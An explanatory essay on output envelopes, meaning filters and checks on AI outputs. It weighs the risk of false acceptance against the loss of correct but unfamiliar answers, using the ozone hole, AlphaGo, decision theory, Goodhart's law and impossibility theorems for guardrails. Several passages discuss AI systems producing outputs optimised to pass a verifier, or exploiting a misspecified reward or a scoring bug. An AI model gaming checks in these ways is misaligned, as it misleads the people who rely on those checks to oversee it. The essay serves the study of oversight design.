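# Conservative Limits on AI Outputs and the Value of Correct Answers Humans Cannot Yet Check

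## What is an output envelope, and what does it reject?

An output envelope is the set of outputs that an AI system may release without further checking. People base it on outputs they have already validated. For instance, a hospital could let a dosing program issue any dose between two limits that its pharmacists accept, and send every other dose to a pharmacist first. Such a limit is appealing because nobody has to understand how the system reached its answer. If outputs of a certain kind have worked before, the next one probably will too. An output very different from anything people have seen may be a malfunction, or a trick that raises the system's proxy score (the measurable score that people use to select or train it) without giving them what they wanted.

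Some correct answers are also far from anything people have seen. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the researchers who worked on them. Some were discoveries and others were exploits of a badly specified goal, and the paper argues that the same optimisation process produces both. A limit based on resemblance to past work cannot easily separate the two, because neither resembles past work.

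### Four kinds of envelope

The simplest envelope is a range check, which measures some quantity f of the output y and passes y only if a ≤ f(y) ≤ b. Range checks take little compute and anyone can read them, but they test nothing about the output except f(y).

A novelty filter compares an output y with earlier accepted outputs. One version measures the distance from y to the nearest accepted output. Another uses a base distribution, which gives the probability p(y) of each output under a trusted source such as human behaviour, and passes y only if p(y) is above some threshold. Neither version checks whether y is correct.

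The third kind relies on an overseer, the person or system that judges an AI's outputs. An overseer can approve something entirely new after following the reasons for it, so this envelope allows about as much as the overseer can understand. In practice it may allow less. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player of the strategy board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues that Meta's program Diplodocus got very good results from an all-or-nothing opening as Germany. Zijlstra suspects that the approach would raise experienced players' average results, but still does not play the full opening because it feels too committal. An overseer can also approve a wrong answer because it reads well.

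In a formal check, the system supplies a certificate, such as a formal proof, that lets anyone check a claim without trusting its source. A program tests the certificate against fixed rules. People have validated those rules rather than a set of past answers, so an answer can pass even if it is unlike any that people have seen. However, someone must be able to write the claim in a formal language, and the check covers only the claim as written. For example, a proof that software meets its specification doesn't cover an important requirement that the specification omits.

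Whichever kind of envelope people use, an output can be inside or outside it, and right or wrong:

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside: the system releases it | Correct release | False acceptance |
| Outside: the system holds it back | False rejection | Correct rejection |

A false acceptance lets a wrong or harmful output through, and a false rejection blocks a correct or useful one. Tightening a range check or novelty filter turns some acceptances into rejections, so it can only reduce false acceptances and add false rejections. False acceptances are also easier to notice. A bad dose that gets through harms a patient and somebody investigates, but when a filter discards a good molecule, nobody makes it or learns that it would have worked. People who adjust an envelope in response to the failures they can see will therefore tend to make it too tight.

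### Unfamiliar, unverified and wrong

When people call an output implausible, they may mean any of three things. An output is unfamiliar if it is unlike earlier accepted outputs. It is unverified if nobody has yet put it through a test that could have exposed an error, so testing can change this status without changing the output. An output is wrong if it is false or harmful, regardless of whether it resembles earlier outputs or has been tested.

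None of these properties implies another. For example, a new proof is still unfamiliar after a proof checker has verified it. A rule of thumb can be familiar to every professional even though nobody has tested it, and it may well be wrong.

An output's unfamiliarity is still evidence that it is bad. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that anyone can play an original move in the board game Go by playing at random. Most such moves are bad, so a filter that rejected a beginner's strange moves would seldom be wrong. How much strangeness should count against an output depends on who or what produced it.

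Poker shows how a judgment based on one producer's outputs can fail for another's. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, partly by using "overbets", bets much larger than the pot. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Noam Brown, who led the Libratus team, explained that a human facing a $100 pot would usually bet between $25 and $100, and perhaps $150 when feeling adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Many strong players had ignored the overbet for years because they associated it with bad players, who go all in for no reason. That inference was reasonable for the opponents they had met, but it failed against one that chose the right hands and moments to overbet. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

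### When checking is easier than finding

An output that falls outside the envelope needs some further check, and for many problems checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand means trying one divisor after another, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a certificate that a computer can check in a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. The certificate need not be easy to find. A weaker overseer can therefore sometimes judge the work of a much stronger system.

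How easily a claim can be checked depends a lot on its form, though. "This delivery route is under 100 kilometres" can be checked quickly by adding up the distances. "No shorter route exists" may have no short check, since the checker must somehow rule out all the other routes. The claim that a move in Go wins by force is also hard to check, because it means the player has a good answer to every possible reply, at every turn until the game ends. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the number of possible board configurations as 10 to the power of 170, which is far too many to go through.

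Checking claims about the physical world requires an instrument or a trial, which can be slow, expensive or faulty. Also, a system trained to pass one particular check may learn to produce wrong answers that pass it. A check that catches ordinary mistakes well can be much weaker against answers optimised to pass it.

### A range check: the Antarctic ozone hole

The ozone hole is the usual cautionary tale about range checks. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2017) recounts the standard version, which Schmidt had often repeated. In May 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published startlingly low springtime ozone readings from Halley station. NASA had been measuring ozone by satellite since the late 1970s but had not reported such low values. According to this account, NASA scientists then rechecked their data and found that their processing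 had discarded the low values as errors.

The NASA team disputes the last part, which is the part relevant to envelopes. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard a version of the story that blamed robust statistical methods. He asked about it at conferences and elsewhere, but nobody could supply facts. Eventually Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team, sent him an account, which Pukelsheim printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). McPeters calls the story a myth and traces it to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

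The satellite's ozone mapper made about 50 million measurements a year, too many for people to inspect individually, so the team wrote software screens to flag suspicious ones. One screen, a range check, flagged ozone totals under 180 Dobson units but kept them in the data. (A total of 180 units is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure.) No reliable measurement that low had appeared before 1983. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) also describes a technical reason for caution. The software estimated ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process readings far outside that range.

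Processing was running about nine months late, so the team reached the October 1983 data only in mid-1984. The number of flags jumped. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. It ruled out a satellite fault, then compared the data with the only suitable ground readings, which came from a well-regarded station at the South Pole. The station was reporting about 300 units, while the satellite showed less than 180.

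The station's figures were wrong because its operators had measured on the wrong wavelengths, and its scientists later withdrew them. Halley's readings would have helped, but the British had not sent them to the international archive. Jonathan Shanklin of the Halley group had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellite data could confirm the low values. His letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments, and nobody had yet processed that season's data. The team got confirmation in October 1984, when the South Pole station sent it new readings directly. In December the team submitted a conference abstract reporting the low ozone, five months before the British paper appeared.

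McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team's record, and Farman's recollection is harsher. In a British Library interview, which a reader quotes beneath Gavin Schmidt's post, Farman says that the software was flagging something like 70% of the October data and that no one was looking. The accounts conflict on whether anyone noticed promptly, but they agree that the software did not delete the readings. Farman also grants that NASA knew before the May publication. The abstract, which Schmidt posted, is the best evidence that the team took the readings seriously before the British paper came out.

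This episode includes all four cells of the table. The satellite's ordinary readings from the rest of the world were inside the range and right. Transmission errors produced some flagged readings every year, which were outside and wrong. The low Antarctic values were outside and right. The South Pole reading of 300 units was inside and wrong, and it seems to have caused more of the delay than the flag did, since the flag drew attention to the anomaly and the normal-looking number made people doubt it. The false rejection delayed NASA by some months. If the software had really deleted everything under 180 units, the team would have had no low readings to go back to.

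### A novelty filter: Move 37 and move 78

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, explained to Haikara in *Behind scenes Google DeepMind challenge match AlphaGo versus Lee Se-dol* that one of the program's neural networks, the policy network, learned to mimic human experts' preferences over possible moves. These learned preferences amount to a base distribution, which is the main ingredient of a novelty filter.

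Move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver of DeepMind says that Go players learn to play it only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some players thought that the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Marc Lanctot and other colleagues in DeepMind's London office were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would unfold. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but that a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

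Michael Redmond, a professional player, told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers had found the often-repeated figure of one in ten thousand in AlphaGo's files, and Google DeepMind gives the same number. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, explains in Google Arts & Culture that the figure is AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a player would choose the move. It measures how unlike human play the move was, not how strong it was. A filter that passed only moves with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming from a human would have blocked the move. Lowering the threshold far enough to admit it would also have admitted moves that experts avoid for good reason.

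AlphaGo could play the move because it did not judge moves only by their likeness to human play. It also searched ahead and used a second network, the value network, to predict the winner. Winning the game is only weak evidence that any one move was good, but this move has some independent support. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), AI Sensei analysed the position with a later program, KataGo, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

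Lee and AlphaGo played their fourth game three days after that one. Hassabis (2016) reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half. Then Lee played move 78, which commentators called brilliant, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Lee won after 180 moves. Google DeepMind gives move 78 the same one-in-ten-thousand probability as Move 37.

*Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond went over the game carefully and became convinced that move 78 did not work. If he was right, AlphaGo had a sufficient reply and missed it, so the move was unsound even though it won the game. A novelty filter would have treated this unfamiliar move just like Move 37, and a check based only on results would have passed both.

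AlphaGo's own evaluation was no better. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported messages from Hassabis saying that the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, when it made the mistake, and that its output did not reflect the error until move 87. During those eight moves, anyone who relied on AlphaGo's confidence to judge the unfamiliar position would have believed that the losing side was ahead.

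## When is an answer nobody can check worth accepting?

Someone who can't check an answer may still have to decide whether to use it. Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. Using it brings a benefit B if it is right and a cost C if it is wrong, both compared with ignoring the answer. On average, accepting it is worth pB − (1 − p)C, while ignoring it is worth zero. Accepting is therefore the better choice when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

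p > C/(B + C).

If B and C are equal, the answer only has to be more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, p must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. Unfamiliarity matters only if it changes p or changes the stakes, for instance because nobody knows how to undo an unfamiliar failure.

### Classifiers that may abstain

This rule is a version of an older one for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, credit the cost-based approach to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Each error carries a penalty and each refusal to answer carries a smaller one, so the classifier should refuse whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for refusing. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a refusal, *Regression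 with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule as answering only when the most likely category has a probability above 1 − c. Compared with refusing, a right answer reduces the loss by c and a wrong one increases it by 1 − c. Putting B = c and C = 1 − c into the acceptance rule gives the same threshold.

People often can't measure the harm from errors and refusals in the same units. They can instead set a maximum error rate and seek as many answers as possible, or set the share of questions to answer and seek the fewest errors. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which is to answer only when the expected loss is below a cutoff.

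*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that AI tests instruct models to answer only if they are more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, or 9 points for t = 0.9. Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above t. Most popular tests have no penalty for wrong answers, so always guessing gives the highest expected score. Researchers have also started to train models with fixed penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one such method, TruthRL, whose penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, which sets the threshold at one half.

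The hard part is knowing p. Chow's rule is optimal if the classifier's probabilities are the true ones, but Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn that it is not appropriate when they are estimated from data. They also distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones, which are unlike the training data. Many classifiers learn only to tell their categories apart, so they have no information about whether an input is novel and can be very confident about something they have no basis for judging. Answers outside an output envelope pose a similar problem because there are few comparable answers from which to estimate p.

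### What a test adds

A test can make an unlikely answer usable. Suppose a test costs k, passes a right answer with probability s and passes a wrong one with probability f, and people accept whatever passes. With probability ps the answer is right and passes, which brings B. With probability (1 − p)f it is wrong and passes, which costs C. Answers that fail bring nothing, so testing is worth

psB − (1 − p)fC − k.

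Suppose an unfamiliar answer has a 5% chance of being right, and accepting it would gain 100 if it is right and lose 1,000 if it is wrong. Accepting it untested has an expected value of 5 − 950 = −945. Now suppose a test passes 90% of right answers, and running it uses resources worth 1. If the test also passes 1% of wrong answers, testing the answer and accepting it only if it passes has an expected value of 4.5 − 9.5 − 1 = −6, so people would do better to ignore the answer. If the test passes only 0.1% of wrong answers, the expected value is 4.5 − 0.95 − 1 = +2.55.

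| Procedure | s | f | Chance that an accepted answer is right | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the answer | – | – | – | 0 |
| Accept it untested | – | – | 5% | −945 |
| One test | 0.9 | 0.01 | 83% | −6 |
| One test that passes every right answer | 1 | 0.01 | 84% | −5.5 |
| One test with fewer false passes | 0.9 | 0.001 | 98% | +2.55 |
| Two independent tests | 0.81 | 0.0001 | 99.8% | +2.90 |

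The false-pass rate, f, affects the test's value far more than s does. Raising s from 0.9 to 1 adds half a unit, while cutting f from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 8.55. Wrong answers outnumber right ones by 19 to 1, and each wrong answer accepted does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. The test breaks even when f is about 0.0037, or one false pass for every 270 wrong answers.

When an answer passes the test, *Odds Law* (2026) multiplies the odds that it is right by s/f. The odds in the example start at 1 to 19. With f = 0.01, a pass multiplies them by 90, to about 4.7 to 1, or an 83% chance of being right. The acceptance rule requires 91%, so people shouldn't accept the answer even if it passes, and the test isn't worth running. In a similar example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), 1% of proposed conclusions are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 1%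 of the wrong ones. Only 48% of the conclusions it accepts are right.

The rarer right answers are, the lower f must be. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses AI systems that generate candidates, verify them, keep whatever passes and retrain on it. Once such a system has used up the easy discoveries, new right answers make up a smaller share of its output, and a previously tolerable false-pass rate starts to let in errors faster than discoveries. The paper calls this the contamination trap. In the example above, if p falls from 5% to 2%, the break-even rate falls from one in 270 to about one in 1,200. If p is below about 1.1%, the test isn't worth running even if it never passes a wrong answer.

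A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The last row of the table assumes this independence, and also that people run the second test only on answers that pass the first. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated calls to a verifier about the same candidate are not independent. If a wrong answer passed because of a blind spot in the test, it will probably pass again. Generating more candidates also has a limit. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) considers a system that keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. However long the system searches, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of accepted answers that are correct.

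Somebody also has to measure f. To be 95% confident that f is below one in 270, a tester would need to try about 810 answers known to be wrong and see none of them pass. These test answers would have to resemble the wrong answers the system will produce, including any that training has tuned to pass.

### Why a high score can mislead

The main evidence for an unfamiliar answer is often that it scored highest out of many. A proxy score is the true value plus some error, so picking the highest score favours both outputs with high true values and outputs whose errors raise their scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option is on average worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

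More searching makes the overestimate bigger. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) considers N equally noisy estimates of the same thing. The highest estimate is the one with the largest error. On average, it is too high by the standard deviation of the errors times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. This multiplier is about 0.85 for three estimates and 2.04 for thirty.

When the options differ in true value, how far to mark down the winner depends on how much of the variation in scores is error. Let the value V and the error E be independent and normal, with mean zero and equal variances, and suppose that an output scores V + E = 6. Since V and E have the same distribution, neither is likelier to be the larger part of the total, so on average each contributes 3. The expected true value is half the score. If the variances differ, the general formula is

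expected value = score × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

Experiments with language models show overestimates of this kind. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. When the set had 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In another experiment, they compared each round's best-scoring rewrite with the average rewrite in that round. With 16 items, the best rewrite's true advantage was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting.

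The highest-scoring answer may still be the best choice. Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. If every option is equally noisy, halving all the scores to correct for the noise leaves their order unchanged. But the acceptance rule compares the answer with doing nothing, so the overestimate matters. If using an answer is worthwhile only when its value exceeds 4, an answer that scores 6 looks good enough, but its expected value after halving is 3, which is too low.

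Scores for strange outputs need a larger discount because they tend to contain more error. People fit a proxy to outputs they have already seen, so its errors on unfamiliar ones have had less correction. If the error variance for strange outputs is nine times the variance of their value, the formula keeps only a tenth of the score. A strange output that scores 10 then has an expected value of 1, while a familiar one that scores 6 and keeps half has an expected value of 3. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case, in which a model is accurate and calibrated on past data, but optimizing over its predictions leads to a treatment from a region with little data, and none of the predicted benefit is real.

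Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian corrections like the one above. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) agree that this works in principle, but say the correction is often too hard to compute and is only as good as its assumptions about the world. They doubt that any assumptions can anticipate the flaws in proposals that a system has optimized to look good under those same assumptions.

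### When errors have heavy tails

When errors are normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected value, but with other errors it can mean a lower one. Suppose that value is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The score usually equals the value, but one output in a thousand exploits a bug that adds 20 points to its score. An output that scores 2 is almost certainly worth 2, but one that scores 20 has almost certainly exploited the bug, and its expected value is zero, the same as that of an output picked at random.

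This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result about heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as people raise the score they require, the expected value of the outputs that qualify eventually falls back to the average for all outputs. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential and the value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without bound.

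Selecting the highest-scoring options can even be harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. As a rough limit when errors have thick tails, they suggest that a score with a 0.9 correlation with the goal should not be used to select fewer than the top 49% of options, and a score with a 0.99 correlation should not be used to select fewer than the top 14%.

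It's unclear how often AI systems face errors this bad. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, programs that score a language model's outputs in place of human judges, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. However, their reassuring result for light tails requires the errors to be independent of the value, and they think this is probably not the case. In one example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), large errors tend to accompany low values, so pushing up the score drives the value towards zero even when the errors have a light tail, and the lighter the tail, the faster this happens.

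### Why Go is a special case

AlphaGo's Move 37 looked strange but scored highly, and it turned out to be good. In *MONA*, a paper about training AI to follow only plans that its overseer approves, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that this success doesn't carry over to most other tasks. They write that the move was very good because "the reward in Go is perfectly specified". Winning is exactly what the players want, so a strategy that wins more often is better, whether or not anyone understands it.

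If the reward might be misspecified, a highly rewarded strategy that nobody understands may be a good one that humans never discovered, or a bad one that led into unfamiliar situations where the reward was wrong. Farquhar and colleagues add that we can't assume humans will notice that this has happened, or be able to tell which explanation is true. The reward can't help them tell, since it would be high in either case. In the odds rule, this means s and f are close, so a pass changes the odds very little. People need other evidence whose errors are unrelated to the reward's.

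The argument holds as a warning about rewards, but it needs a qualification about Go. The exact reward is the result of a finished game. AlphaGo chose its moves using estimates of that result, which could be badly wrong, as in the fourth game. The exact reward does provide a way to correct these estimates, because a program can play huge numbers of games to the end and count the wins. A strange move from a program with such a record deserves some trust, though it may still be a mistake.

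Some goals can be defined more exactly than others. Farquhar and colleagues describe winning as clearly defined in chess and fairly well defined in the video game StarCraft, although people may implicitly expect limits there, such as a cap on actions per minute. For open-ended tasks like conversation or using a computer, it is hard to write down a reward that matches what people intend.

### Believing, testing and acting

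People can use an answer in several limited ways without fully relying on it, and C is different for each. Suppose an AI system proposes an unfamiliar compound as an antibiotic, and chemists give it a 5% chance of working.

Believing that a compound has a 5% chance of working as an antibiotic does almost no harm, even if it turns out to be useless. Treating it as a proven antibiotic is more harmful, because other people may build on the claim. In the retraining loops that Avestimehr and colleagues study, an accepted error also influences what the system generates next.

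Testing the compound in a dish takes some money and a few days of work. If it fails, the chemists have lost k and little else, so a 5% chance of success can easily be enough to justify the test. But some tests have a substantial C of their own. A trial in patients can injure them, so it requires stronger evidence than a laboratory test.

Prescribing the compound widely exposes people to all the harm an error could cause. With the stakes in the earlier example, it is justified only if the answer has a more than 91% chance of being correct. A compound can therefore be worth testing even when that chance is far too low to justify prescribing it. Acting on an unchecked answer carried much less risk in Go, where AlphaGo would have lost a game if Move 37 had been a blunder.

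An envelope that deletes unfamiliar outputs, instead of flagging them as NASA's range check did, rules out testing along with acting.

People can also lower the required probability, C/(B + C), by making an action easier to undo, which reduces C without reducing B. Acting on a smaller scale usually reduces B and C together, so the required probability stays about the same, but it limits the total damage and may reveal whether the answer is right.

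The requirements are much stricter for actions that nobody can undo. If the loss from an error in the earlier example were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the required probability would rise to 99.99%, and the test would be worth using only if it passed fewer than about four of every million wrong answers. Showing with 95% confidence that a test is that good would require running it on roughly 800,000 known wrong answers without it passing any of them.

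## Could a better filter reject only the wrong answers?

A filter can avoid all false acceptances by blocking everything, or all false rejections by passing everything. Avoiding both is harder, and Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that for some policies no program can do it.

In this model, a policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a filter is a program that takes an output and always finishes with a verdict of "block" or "pass". A sound filter blocks every forbidden output but may also block permitted ones. An exact filter blocks every forbidden output and no others. A policy is decidable if some program can determine, for any text and in a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids it.

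The main theorem assumes that the AI system could produce any finite text. An exact filter is then possible if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, any sound filter must block infinitely many permitted outputs.

### Why the theorem holds

One direction is immediate. If a program can decide the policy, people can use that program as the filter.

For the other direction, suppose an exact filter exists. Running it on a text shows whether the policy forbids that text. If the filter also uses the user's prompt, a program can find a prompt to give it by trying prompts and random seeds in turn until the model produces the text. This search always ends because every text is a possible output. An exact filter therefore decides the policy, so if no program can decide the policy, no exact filter exists.

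Suppose a filter for an undecidable policy made only five mistakes. Adding a list of those five texts with the correct verdicts would make it exact, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number of mistakes, so the filter must make infinitely many. This holds even if nobody knows which texts to list, because the theorem rules out the corrected program's existence, not just our ability to find it. A sound filter never passes a forbidden output, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones.

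Many policies that people might want are undecidable. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose a policy forbids programs that would ever delete a file. For any program M, we can write a new program that first simulates M, without touching any files, and then deletes a file if the simulation finishes. The new program violates the policy if and only if M finishes, so an exact filter for this policy would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable. A filter that is a language model faces the same limit.

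### True statements of arithmetic

One example is a filter meant to pass true statements about whole numbers and block false ones. The statements can use addition, multiplication and phrases like "for every number", so they include "there is no largest prime".

Suppose the filter never passes a falsehood. A program could apply it to every statement of arithmetic, in order of length, and print the ones that pass, producing a list of truths. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing falsehoods, so the list must omit at least one truth. If it omitted only finitely many, a program could add them to complete the list, which the theorem rules out. The filter must therefore reject infinitely many truths.

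A filter could search for a proof of each statement from a fixed set of true axioms and block the statement if it finds none within a million steps. It would block truths whose proofs take too long to find and truths that have no proof from those axioms. Allowing more steps or adding more true axioms would let more truths through, but the filter would always block infinitely many others.

People can get an exact filter by changing the policy. One option is to allow only statements that use addition but not multiplication, since Amer and colleagues note that truth is decidable for these. Another is to pass a statement only if it comes with a valid proof from the axioms. This policy is decidable because a program can check each step of a proof, and proof checkers enforce it. But it also forbids true statements that come without a proof.

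We can't tell from the number of blocked truths whether any of them matter. A filter could in principle contain the correct verdict for every statement short enough for a person to read, so that the only truths it withheld would be too long to read. Amer and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show that the blocked outputs include valuable discoveries. But they argue that nobody should assume they don't, since a filter on a research tool might withhold the hypothesis that leads to a remedy. Only an exact filter can guarantee that it preserves every permitted output that could turn out to be indispensable. A weaker guarantee, that at least one output serving each need gets through, may still be achievable.

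### What the theorem leaves open

Real systems limit the length of their outputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A length limit leaves finitely many possible outputs, so an exact filter exists, if only as a table of verdicts. There are about 3 × 10^141 strings of 100 lowercase letters, so nobody could write out such a table even for short texts. An exact filter that needs fewer resources may exist for a particular system, but no single algorithm can produce the right filter for every length limit if the underlying policy is undecidable.

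Stopping an action can also be easier than predicting it. No filter can predict for every program, from its text alone, whether it will delete a file, but a monitor can watch the program run and stop it just before it does. Such a monitor stops every harmful action and no others if people can list the harmful actions and the monitor can check each action in time to stop it. This doesn't help when the harm lies in what a text says, because the monitor must then determine whether a statement is false before delivering it, just as the filter must.

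The theorem also sets no lower limit on the average error rate. Suppose a finite collection of outputs accounts for more than 99% of what a system produces. A filter could pass the permitted outputs in that collection and block everything else. It would be sound, and less than 1% of the system's outputs would be false rejections. Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for every policy and every target error rate above zero, although no general method can build it for an undecidable policy.

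This filter is an output envelope made from the system's most common outputs, so all its errors are on rare ones. A new proof or an unusual molecule is likely to be rare, so such a filter could have a low average error rate and still block every discovery.

Average error is also a poor measure of the risk from attackers. If one user in a thousand is an attacker, and one attack in ten gets a forbidden output that does 1,000,000 units of harm, the expected loss is at least 100 units per use, even if the filter almost never errs with ordinary users.

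### Systems that answer correctly or abstain

People could build a system that says "don't know" whenever it might be wrong, instead of filtering its answers. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and able to reason at human level. They call a system accurate if it is right whenever it answers, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. An accurate system that people trust must therefore miss some problems that people can solve.

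One version concerns deciding whether a program finishes on every input. It uses a program G, constructed for a given AI system A. G takes as input a pair consisting of another program P and a record of A examining P. If the record is genuine and ends with A declaring that P always finishes, G runs P on this same pair and gives a different output from P's. Otherwise, G stops at once.

If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs P only after A has declared that P finishes. But an accurate A can never declare that G always finishes. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that declaration. G would then have to produce an output different from its own, which is impossible. A must therefore answer "don't know" about G, even though anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that G always finishes.

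Retraining A to recognise G doesn't remove the problem, since the new system has its own version of G. Adding a time limit doesn't remove it either. For any limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it doesn't finish within T steps, but A must output "don't know" for this program unless A itself runs for nearly T steps. They also relax the accuracy requirement so that the system's stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, the system always abstains on some program that finishes with a probability of at least 99%.

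The people in this proof have no special insight. Their proof that G finishes assumes that A is accurate, and it fails if A is not. A could still safely report that "if A is accurate, G always finishes". The problems are also worst cases built to defeat one particular system, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### How reviewers score unfamiliar proposals

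The theorems don't show how often people reject good work because it is unfamiliar. Peer review, in which researchers judge others' proposals and papers, provides some evidence. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at a US medical school. It attracted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease. The team recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

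To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers then calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life-science papers. They analysed the 689 reviewer-proposal pairs for which they had enough information about the applicants, adjusting for topic, presentation and the applicant's publication record. On a straight-line fit, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of the scores. But scores rose with novelty at first, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the fall.

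Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random, but they couldn't randomly assign how novel each proposal was. Nobody knew the proposals' true quality either, so the researchers could not rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average, in which case the low scores would be reasonable estimates. They favour the explanation that experts misjudge novel ideas by extending their existing knowledge too far. If so, averaging more reviewers' scores won't help, because the reviewers share the error.

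Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than reviewers whose work was furthest from it. Because assignment was random, this effect is causal, and it suggests that experts notice more flaws.

Archival evidence from a much larger programme also shows a penalty for risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied more than 100,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health made between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far investigators moved from their earlier work and how much they stood out from others in their field. On all four measures, the agency renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the penalty tended to be larger for more novel research. Risky projects presumably fail more often, so some of these refusals may have been right.

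The penalty may arise partly because reviewers give more weight to a proposal's risks than to its strengths. *Peer review* (2022) found in an experiment with mock review comments that risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than strengths did. Funding rules can add to the effect. *Choose Your Moments* points out that agencies typically average reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones.

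### When the work comes with results

Journals judge finished work, and their decisions contain information about its quality. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that previously rejected manuscripts received, on average, about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes an economics study by Card and DellaVigna in which reviewers' scores predicted later citations even among rejected papers.

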